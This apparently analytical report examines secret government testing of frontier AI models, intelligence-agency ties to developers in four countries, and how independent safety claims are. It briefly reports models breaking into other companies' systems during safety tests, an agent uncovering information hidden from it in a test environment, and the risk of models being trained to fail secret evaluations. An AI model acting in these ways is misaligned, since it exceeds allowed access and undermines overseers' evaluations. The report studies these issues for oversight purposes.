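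Officials went over the final version of the framework with selected companies on 4 August. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft took part, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia did too. Companies that were not invited did not learn the contents.

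Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". A closed-source model is one that the developer keeps on its own computers instead of letting anyone download it. According to Protect Democracy's summary of the reports, the model would spend the 30-day review in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the company's own employees would have restricted access to it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

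Leaving out open models is odd, because early access to them would be at least as useful as early access to closed ones. A hacker can copy an open model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it afterwards. The Daily Signal reported on 5 August that officials had told the companies they were considering whether to include open models.

The secrecy also affects competition. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers complained about the unpublished rules, and that critics warned Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". Even developers that knew more were confused. In late August, people familiar with the matter told KEYT, a Californian television station, that AI companies were still unsure which types of model the government would review.

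The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, Protect Democracy's lawsuit had prompted one of the agencies, the White House science office, to start releasing records. The office handed over 132 pages, nearly all redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported on 15 September that the pages revealed little except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lawyer expected to agree a schedule for further releases soon.

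### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Three days after the executive order, the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on how the military and the intelligence agencies should use AI. The memorandum is mainly about models that the agencies use themselves, whereas the order is about models that developers plan to release to others. The memorandum also gives the NSA several more roles.

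It directs the NSA's AI Security Center, together with other agencies, to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October. The agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and help protect data centres and vet company staff. A developer might welcome the vetting as protection against foreign spies, but it would also give intelligence officials a say in who works on the most advanced models.

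By the same date, the NSA's director, acting for the defence secretary, and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. White House officials would review the methods "prior to publication, where appropriate", so some may never be published. A classified annex was due by 3 September.

Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year to the memorandum's rule on ending contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, such as the one against "kill switches". The permitted reasons include "test and evaluation arrangements", so a company could lose its ordinary contracts while an agency continued to test its models. The NSA's "experimental" use of Mythos would fit such an exception, though this is only a guess.

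The NSA's testing role predates June 2026. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which the new one replaces, told the agency to develop classified tests of how much AI models could help hackers. At the time, CAISI's predecessor was to be the developers' main contact for voluntary testing. The new arrangement puts the NSA in charge of the most consequential decision. The agency now helps write the tests, judges the results, advises developers on security and wants to use the models.

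An intelligence agency that tests AI models can have conflicting reasons to disclose or withhold what it finds. If a model is excellent at breaking into networks, the agency has a reason to warn the public, but also a reason to keep the finding quiet if it breaks into foreign networks itself. The executive order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model during early access. Those limits are to be set out in the unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may use a developer's test copy for its own operations.

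### The halt on CAISI's reports

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's article.

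The public learned of the instruction only through this leak. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The report is probably accurate, because it names one of the officials responsible, who could easily have denied it, and is consistent with the earlier deletion of the May announcement.

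Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, responded to the report in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible", to allow it to publish its research. He praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask for the agency to have a smaller role. He argued mainly that open findings help American researchers and companies, citing the DeepSeek reports, which had warned businesses about security flaws in those models.

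The two reports he cited, however, were about a Chinese competitor's models, which anyone could download and test. The halt probably had less effect on public knowledge of unreleased American models, because CAISI had published so little about them. But it removed the most likely place for findings about them to appear in future.

The administration does not appear to have lifted the instruction. NIST launched a new evaluation programme on 27 July. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as using exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The launch does not show that CAISI has resumed its reports, because a government can publish scores on ordinary tasks while still withholding its findings on hacking or weapons.

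### The August talks and the Super Intelligence Force

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026, Defense One) reports that in early August the White House was also discussing undisclosed safety measures with the companies. That week Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". The companies were proposing ideas partly to keep their federal contracts, so they had a commercial reason to take part as well as a safety one.

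The talks took place around the same time as the meeting on the framework and may have overlapped with it. It is not publicly known whether the talks produced an agreement. The latest sign is a late August statement to KEYT by a White House official, who said the administration "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on carrying out the framework. This is weak evidence, since the phrase could describe anything from detailed negotiations to occasional calls.

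The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The executive order had given Clayton's office no role in deciding which models are covered, though the memorandum gave it a role in writing test methods. His appointment is good evidence that the White House wants an intelligence official to coordinate some of its work on AI, but much weaker evidence that the intelligence agencies are testing more models, because a task force can advise or coordinate without testing anything. It is unclear how the task force's work relates to the NSA director's decisions.

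### Arguments for and against secret tests

The best argument for classified tests is that the NSA knows things that a civilian laboratory does not. For example, it may know of an unfixed software flaw that foreign hackers are using. Testers can check whether a model finds the same flaw on its own, which is a realistic measure of the danger. Publishing the test would reveal the flaw to other hackers.

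Secrecy also protects the test, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them or might accidentally include the answers in its training data. Criminals could use a published ranking of models by hacking ability to choose a tool. According to the Congressional Research Service, early review might help officials find weaknesses and possible abuses sooner.

Some people also defend keeping the rules secret. A Semafor columnist criticised the secrecy but argued that the government was not really hiding anything, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". On this view, the methods are so new that publishing them would resolve little. Others told KEYT that officials needed flexibility because the technology changes so fast.

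The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot catch mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is covered if it solves at least 30 of 50 secret tasks, and that it is scored as solving 31. If two of those were counted by mistake, the true result is 29 and the model should not be covered. A developer could find the error if it had access to the tasks, but not from the result alone, and the order does not require officials to explain how they reached the result. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, made the related point that outsiders need to know whether a problem comes from the model or from a mistake in setting it up.

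The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. Their staff can handle secret material, and the centres do not depend on developers' money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The centres' review would probably catch technical errors but cause some delay. It would offer less protection against political pressure, because the Department of Defense pays for several of these centres and is also the NSA's parent department.

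The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center doubted that the administration could oversee AI risks at all, citing its cuts to government agencies.

There are strong reasons to keep the individual tasks secret, and fairly strong reasons to withhold detailed results about an unreleased model. The case for keeping the framework secret is weak, because publishing its rules on how long officials keep a model, what they may do with it and how companies become trusted partners would not help anyone hack. The White House official who defended withholding those rules gave no security reason.

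### Which parts leave public traces

| Part of the programme | Public trace | Main difficulty in reading it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Announcements, one since deleted | They do not name the agencies that send testers |
| CAISI's results | A few reports, up to May 2026 | Most tests never led to a report |
| The NSA's tests and threshold | The order that created them | The contents are classified |
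| A "covered" label | Only what officials or developers choose to disclose | Silence is likely with or without a label |
| Early access | A release that reaches selected users first | Developers also do this for their own reasons |
| The framework | Leaks and redacted records | The sources were briefed by the government or took part |

A staged release is weak evidence that the government has reviewed a model, though it is the easiest sign to over-read. The timing fits a government review if a developer gives a new model to a few selected organisations and releases it to the public a month later. It also fits a developer's own caution: Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, before the order existed, because it worried about misuse. As an invented example, if developers would stage the release of a powerful hacking model 80% of the time when the government has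 reviewed it and 60% of the time when it has not, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3.

A stated reason is more useful than the timing. When OpenAI said it was limiting a release at the government's request, outsiders learned that officials had intervened, but not whether the NSA had tested the model. Trusted partners are another possible source of information. The government does not name them, but there may be dozens for a single model, and a bank or power company has less practice at keeping secrets than the NSA.

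## The same signs in Britain, China and France

A company that works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is working with part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, does similar work but belongs to the prime minister's services rather than to a spy agency, so working with it would be a much weaker sign of an intelligence tie. Disclosure rules also differ, so a sign may be missing in one country because that country never publishes it.

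The standard of proof should be the same in every country. A document or a named official connecting a particular company with a particular agency is strong evidence anywhere. A government's claim about a rival country's company is weak evidence if nobody outside that government can check it, whether the claim comes from Washington or Beijing.

### Britain

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for the government. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. In a statement published by Parliament, a minister said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Its partners would include the defence ministry's science laboratory, the "national security community" and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).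 The AI Now Institute criticised the change as a turn towards defence and national security uses of AI.

British officials are fairly open about the UK AI Security Institute's intelligence links. In an article for Security Matters magazine, Sims listed GCHQ, the NCSC and the institute among the partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which started with £8.22 million of government money. The institute names Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as its interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI and once led OpenAI's governance team. These appointments are strong evidence of a tie between GCHQ and the institute, but they don't show that GCHQ buys anything from OpenAI or any other developer.

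The institute relies on developers' consent, as CAISI does in the United States. The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both are public, and neither is legally binding.

Axios reported in April 2026 that the NSA's British counterparts had said they had access to Mythos. The best-documented British access is the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos Preview, which found that the model could exploit poorly secured systems. The institute planned further tests on simulated networks with active defences, and directed readers to its "colleagues" at the NCSC for security advice. The published test doesn't show whether GCHQ's staff used the model themselves or only saw the institute's results.

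The UK AI Security Institute still publishes a good deal. Besides the Mythos test, it lists a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents and work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI. Another post describes an AI agent that worked out the institute's name inside a test environment meant to hide it. In June, by contrast, American officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. The British publications show that a government tester can work closely with an intelligence agency and still report on named models, though outsiders cannot tell which results the institute has held back.

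Because access is voluntary, the institute can also lose it. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, the company let similar American organisations test the model before release but not the institute. The institute had never before missed such a test of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision worried British officials. In June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals, so the company may have been wary of giving another government a more permissive one. This is a guess, but it would explain the missed test without any quarrel between Anthropic and Britain.

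Public records would probably not show whether GCHQ buys directly from a frontier developer, so the lack of a published contract is almost no evidence that none exists. British procurement law exempts the intelligence agencies, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to GCHQ. Other departments can also withhold any information that relates to GCHQ. In the United States, people who want the NSA's records can at least sue for them.

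### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

China passed its National Intelligence Law in 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for this help.

Western officials often treat Article 7 as proof that any Chinese company will spy on request. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired*, a 2024 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, takes this view and describes the duty as binding on all Chinese people everywhere. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security, argued more carefully in 2017 that earlier Chinese laws had mostly required people to help catch foreign spies, and that this one seemed to add a duty to help China's own agencies gather intelligence.

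Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, replied that the law gave the state no power to make Huawei plant back doors in its equipment. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, also thinks Article 7 is narrower than many foreigners assume, partly because it requires help only "in accordance with the law". But Daum doubts this matters much in practice, since the Communist Party can put pressure on a company whatever the statute requires. Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, reached a similar conclusion about the lawyers' opinion, because a company that refused to help the state could not count on a Chinese court to protect it.

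Daum and Clarke have the stronger argument. There is real disagreement over the wording of Article 7, but a Chinese company's ability to refuse depends much more on politics than on the article. The law gives outsiders reason to start with a higher probability that any large Chinese developer would help if asked. Because it applies to all of them equally, it cannot be used to distinguish developers that have helped from those that have not.

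The United States and Britain also have laws that compel secret help. Section 702 allowed the US government to demand data from the companies in the PRISM slides, and Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers order communications companies to assist with surveillance and forbids the companies to reveal the order. In both countries, independent judges must approve parts of the process and a company can challenge a demand, so Apple or Google can resist in ways that a Chinese company can't. But the existence of such a law is the same kind of evidence in the United States, Britain and China.

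Under the secrecy duty in Article 7, a Chinese company that had helped an intelligence agency would have to hide it, so its denial would be no more informative than Crypto AG's denials were.

### The allegations about DeepSeek

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said this support went beyond letting the military use DeepSeek's open models. The story, which Air Freight News carried as *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*, also reports claims that DeepSeek was passing user information to China's surveillance apparatus and had provided technology services to military research institutions.

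The official offered little that outsiders could check. The official's main evidence was that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's military) and related organisations, but Reuters could not independently verify those records. US lawmakers had earlier cited DeepSeek's own privacy statements and said the company sent American users' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier. State-owned companies dominate Chinese telecoms, so many Chinese internet services with no intelligence ties would have a similar connection.

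Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, have since found dozens of Chinese military procurement notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number, since the platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. The Jerusalem Post reports that Reuters saw a dozen such tenders, and NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that Reuters saw only one tender that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. These counts probably overlap with each other and with the official's 150, because they draw on the same kind of record.

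Some of the requests appear to be for intelligence work. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a system using a DeepSeek model to translate, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes this request and another from a unit in Anhui province for a hacking practice range that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick, researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre, caution that such documents cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, similarly said that the sources for its study of the PLA's interest in generative AI for intelligence showed what people in the military were exploring, not necessarily official policy.

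The tenders are good evidence that the military wants DeepSeek's models, but poor evidence that DeepSeek helps the military, because anyone can download the models and build on them without the company's knowledge. Cheung and Lau discuss one contract winner at length, Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer company that supplies hardware built on Huawei chips. If, to use invented numbers, there were a 95% chance that the PLA's tenders would name DeepSeek with the company's help and a 90% chance without it, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.06, however many tenders researchers found.

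If operators at US Cyber Command chose one of DeepSeek's open models, nobody would conclude that DeepSeek was working for Cyber Command. Conversely, Google was working on Project Maven even though its name was missing from the procurement records.

DeepSeek has a documented tie to the Chinese state through its shareholders. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that Fortune (2026) also lists among DeepSeek's backers, invested about $150 million in June 2026. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that the fund was the only outside investor that kept voting rights and could sell its shares without waiting. At a valuation of more than $50 billion, its stake is at most 0.3% of the company. The stake gives the government a vote and probably a good view of DeepSeek's plans, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek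 works for a spy agency.

US officials have since acted against DeepSeek, though without publishing better evidence. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reports that a committee of several departments approved adding the company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had still not published the listing. The committee's approval makes the allegation somewhat more credible, because officials outside the State Department presumably saw the evidence. But they may have acted on the claims about smuggled chips rather than those about intelligence.

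In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published a July order that removes DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. The reasons quoted in KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* are that using the product "may result in" a transfer of sensitive data and that the models "may contain malware". A government can reasonably ban a product because of such risks without showing that the company has done anything wrong. Officials can also have other motives for declaring a danger, as the Department of Defense's treatment of Anthropic shows.

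DeepSeek has not answered the allegations in any of this coverage. It did not respond to Reuters in June or October 2025, or to the Associated Press about the ban. Chan (2026) is headlined *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, but the reply came from Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, who accused Washington of "overstretching" the idea of national security. A truthful denial might have helped DeepSeek abroad, but publicly distancing itself from the Chinese military could have hurt it at home. Its silence is therefore very weak evidence for or against the allegations.

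The Chinese military is almost certainly using DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau report that one of the designers of its J-15 and J-35 fighters has said publicly that his team uses them. DeepSeek itself plausibly gives the military technical help, and the pressure on Chinese firms makes this perhaps more likely than not. The claim that it helps an intelligence agency rests almost entirely on the word of American officials. The first report that the NSA was using Mythos also relied on anonymous sources, but within four months several news organisations had added accounts of their own. A State Department spokesperson repeated the department's DeepSeek allegation in October 2025, but this did not add an independent source.

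American legislators have since paid more attention to another Chinese developer, Zhipu, which is already on the Entity List. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report by two committees on Chinese models. One annex covers Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force, the PLA's cyberwarfare branch. Another is classified, so the committees may have evidence that the public cannot assess.

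### France

Mistral, France's leading AI developer, has announced its military ties much as American companies have. In March 2025 AMIAD, the AI agency of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, signed a first agreement with the company, aimed at what the ministry called a strategic *rapprochement*. The ministry then awarded Mistral a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026, according to Army Recognition. In April, Mistral (2026) described joint research with AMIAD on robotics, automation and embedded systems, and on models that handle images as well as text.

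The framework lets the armed forces and the ministry's directorates and services use Mistral's models and software. That wording is broad enough to cover France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, and its military intelligence directorate, which both belong to the ministry, as the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense. Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* names three affiliated bodies that may also use the models and software, none of which is an intelligence agency: the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service.

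The agreement is therefore strong evidence of a tie between Mistral and the ministry but weak evidence of one with the DGSE. Mistral also releases some models for anyone to download, so by the standard applied to DeepSeek, even a report that French spies used its models would not establish a tie with the DGSE. French intelligence agencies quite likely do use them, given that the government wants technology independent of foreign suppliers, but no public document or named official has confirmed it as Anthropic did when it named intelligence agencies as customers for Claude.

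A clearance requirement is no more revealing in France than in the United States. In 2025, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces advertised for an engineer to build AI agents at AMIAD, its military AI agency, and asked for a special clearance. The job was at AMIAD, not at Mistral, and a military AI agency would have such jobs whichever company supplied its models.

### Four signs in four countries

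| Sign | United States | Britain | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Defence agreements partly public; most intelligence purchases hidden | GCHQ exempt from procurement law | Many military tenders public; they name DeepSeek's models, not DeepSeek as supplier | Mistral's framework announced; no intelligence user named |
| Appointments | Former NSA director on OpenAI's board | GCHQ's former AI chief at the government tester | Little public information | A former digital minister, Cédric O, was an early adviser to Mistral |
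| Clearances | Advertisements; Anthropic's Top Secret clearance disclosed in court | Common in sensitive government jobs | A contractor building on DeepSeek can do classified work | Required for a job at AMIAD |
| Government testing | NSA decides which models are "covered" | Civilian institute works openly with GCHQ | Security assessment required for public chatbots | Evaluation institute includes ANSSI, not the DGSE |

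China's row for testing is the least useful as a sign, although it appears to show the closest government involvement. Every company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must go through a security assessment, largely to control what the chatbot tells people, so passing one is not evidence that a company works with intelligence agencies.

China's military tenders are surprisingly open. CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 different organisations in 2023 and 2024. A similar search of American awards would miss many prototype agreements. The Chinese notices are still a poor source on intelligence ties, because the military can leave secret purchases out and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, publishes little about what it buys. CSET's collection also ends just before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, so finding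 few mentions of the company there would not be evidence against such ties.

DeepSeek's absence from the published Entity List also means little. When Malay Mail reported the story in June, the Commerce Department had added no companies to the list for eight months, and officials had reportedly held back more than 100 names to avoid angering Beijing. The lack of a pre-release test in Britain is more informative, because the institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models and the press learned within days that it had not tested this one.

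The biggest gaps are in the kinds of evidence that revealed most about the American companies. The Intercept got the Pentagon's contracts by suing for them, Anthropic's lawsuit produced sworn statements about Claude Gov, and officials talked to reporters about the NSA. Britain and France have courts and a free press, but they keep more about their spy agencies secret. In China, a developer would be unlikely to sue the military, and an employee who described secret work to a journalist could go to prison for a long time. Counting public signs would therefore make American developers look closest to their intelligence agencies, even if Chinese developers were closer.

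## What the ties mean for the independence of safety claims

Public signs can establish that a developer works with an intelligence agency, but they rarely show whether that work affects what the developer tells everyone else. The concern is greatest for safety claims, a developer's public statements about what its model can do, how it behaves or how its use is restricted. Customers, journalists and legislators often have little other evidence on these points.

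### Three questions about a claim

For any safety claim, a reader can ask whether it is true, whether the company has a motive to slant it, and whether an outsider can check it. These are separate questions, though people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another. A claim can be true even if the company profits from it or nobody can check it.

The answers are connected, though, because a company that expects someone to check its claims has less to gain from distorting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with a safe model calls it safe 95% of the time. A company with an unsafe model calls it safe 60% of the time if nobody can check, but only 5% of the time if someone can. The claim's likelihood ratio is then about 1.6 when nobody can check it and 19 when someone can, although the company's motive is the same in both cases.

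In October 2026, for example, a group of Anthropic employees said they had worked out how the seeds of some widely used encryption standards were generated. The seeds are random-looking numbers that the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas had reportedly produced in 1997, and some cryptographers had long worried that they concealed a deliberate weakness. The employees had a motive to exaggerate because there was a bounty for the answer. But Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate version of the algorithm to verify their answer, so accepting it no longer required trusting Anthropic.

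### Four kinds of safety claim

| Claim | Motive to shade it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark results | Strong: the company wants to look capable and safe | A lot, once the model is on sale |
| Restrictions on use | Strong: the company wants to look strict | Some of the wording, but hardly ever whether users obey it |
| Models built for government | Strong: agencies want fewer refusals, while the public may want more | Almost nothing |
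| Warnings of danger | Mixed | The evidence, if the company publishes it; otherwise only later events |

Anyone who pays for access to a released model can repeat a public test on it. A company can still pick tests that flatter its model, but others can pick different ones. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). A competitor has more reason than the developer to look hard for faults, though each company also knew that its own models' results were about to be published by the other. The tests covered only publicly available models, so they are little help in judging the versions that agencies use.

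Restrictions on use are harder to check. Readers could see that OpenAI's promises were broader than its published contract excerpts, but not whether the military complied with either. Sometimes the developer can't check compliance itself, as Anthropic established in court for Claude Gov.

Claims about models built for government are the hardest to check. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. Outsiders can't buy Claude Gov, so they can't repeat the tests. The claim also covers only the testing, not the results, which can differ for a model trained to refuse less often. OpenAI's assurance that it is not supplying the military with models that have their "guardrails off" also leaves open how many guardrails remain.

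It is often unclear whether a company's interests favour issuing a warning, but a reader can learn more from what the warning costs the company than from its tone. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Some of the signatories sell security products, so the warning could bring them business. Five days later OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful functions at first, which meant giving up some early sales. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince investors that their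 businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not too risky.

### The conflict of interest in forecasting risks for a customer

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that the "risk forecasting" exercises in the 2025 defence agreements give the companies a conflict of interest. The department can't easily correct a slanted forecast, and the forecast may influence what it buys. Officials have a reason to buy American models faster if a developer predicts that China will soon have a dangerous model, and a reason to buy less if it predicts that its own model will be too unreliable to help choose targets. The forecasts can lean towards the first kind without anyone lying if staff spend more time on the dangers that suit their employer.

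In an extract from The Intercept on the AI Now Institute's website, Khlaaf also questions whether companies whose models broke into other organisations' networks during testing are fit to help design safeguards. She calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" for companies to take over decisions about life-or-death risks, and would rather the public relied on independent assessment. The break-ins support her case less strongly than the conflict of interest does. They show poor control over the models, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, which suggests the companies will sometimes report bad news about themselves.

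An agency that breaks into foreign networks wants a model that is good at it, and the developer wants to sell one. If the same agency also tests the model, both may prefer a verdict that lets the sale go ahead, and the people whom the model might harm have no say in it.

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the agencies' role can answer that the agencies know about threats that nobody else does. The NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers probably does make its tests more realistic. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) goes too far in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them, since CAISI tests them too.

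That expertise is a good reason to consult the agencies but a weaker reason to let them make the final decision, because it does not remove their motives or let anyone check their work. The agency that knows most about a weakness may also be exploiting it. In April 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious bug in common encryption software, and had used it. The NSA denied this, and outsiders still can't tell who was right. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recalls the case and argues that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal such flaws favours secrecy. A civilian tester can draw on an agency's knowledge without giving it the final decision, as Britain's AI Security Institute does with GCHQ.

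Another reply, that the agencies suffer if a model fails, is persuasive for failures that hurt the agency itself. If a model invents facts in an intelligence report or leaks secrets, the agency has a strong reason to find out and change suppliers. It has much less reason to look for harm to other people, such as the improper use of Americans' data. An agency that finds a fault also has a reason to fix it quietly. When officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports in June, they expected it to carry on testing.

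Anthropic gave up defence work rather than drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is better evidence of independence than any statement, because Anthropic knew that refusing could cost it far more than the contract was worth. The company almost certainly meant what it said about those two limits. Its refusal is weaker evidence about its test results and forecasts, because a company can be firm about how customers use its model and still be too optimistic about how the model behaves. It is also only one company's decision. OpenAI signed its own deal for classified networks a day after Anthropic refused, so the next developer to consider refusing will know that a competitor may take its place.

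### Evidence from pollution audits and drug studies

Intelligence agencies' tests of AI models are too new and secret for anyone to have measured this kind of bias well, but researchers have measured it in other fields where the people reporting on a product depend on its maker.

The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for it and left the other 240 under the old rules. For the 233 factories, they:

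- assigned auditors at random;
- paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements;
- in the second year, paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (smoke and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory complied when it did not. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between readings.

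These figures show that an auditor's approval was weak evidence of compliance under the old rules. Out of 100 factories, 41 met the limit, but auditors reported that 93 did. Even if all 41 were among the 93, a favourable report raised the probability that a factory was complying only from 41% to 44%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.13.

The Gujarat auditors were most like a private laboratory that a developer hires to test its model. The NSA, by contrast, pays the developer, so it doesn't have to please the company to earn a fee. But a tester that needs a developer's goodwill to see a model early may hesitate to be harsh. The NSA also wants to use some of the models, whereas the Gujarat auditors had no use for the factories' products. Repeat measurements are the part of the experiment that applies best to AI. They require a second tester who can see the model and the tasks, which is difficult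 when both are secret. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much repeat measurements would achieve alone.

The evidence on drug studies is broader but less clean. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical-device studies by who had paid for them. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The review had too few studies to tell whether sponsorship affected findings on side effects.

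Some of the gap may be innocent, because sponsorship wasn't random and a company may pay to test only its most promising drugs. But poor methods didn't explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). A company can run a careful study and still get a favorable result, for example by testing its drug against a weak competitor or leaving disappointing studies unpublished.

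A developer that publishes tests of its own model is much like a drug company, because it chooses the tests, the comparisons and the results it reports. The NSA is less like one, because it does not make more money when a model sells well, but it may still be reluctant to find fault with a model that its staff rely on. The figures from Gujarat and the drug studies don't show how large any such bias would be. But the drug studies do show that good technique isn't enough to rule out bias, so an agency's technical skill only partly addresses the conflict of interest.

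### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). This claim is very probably true, but outsiders can barely check it. The companies did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

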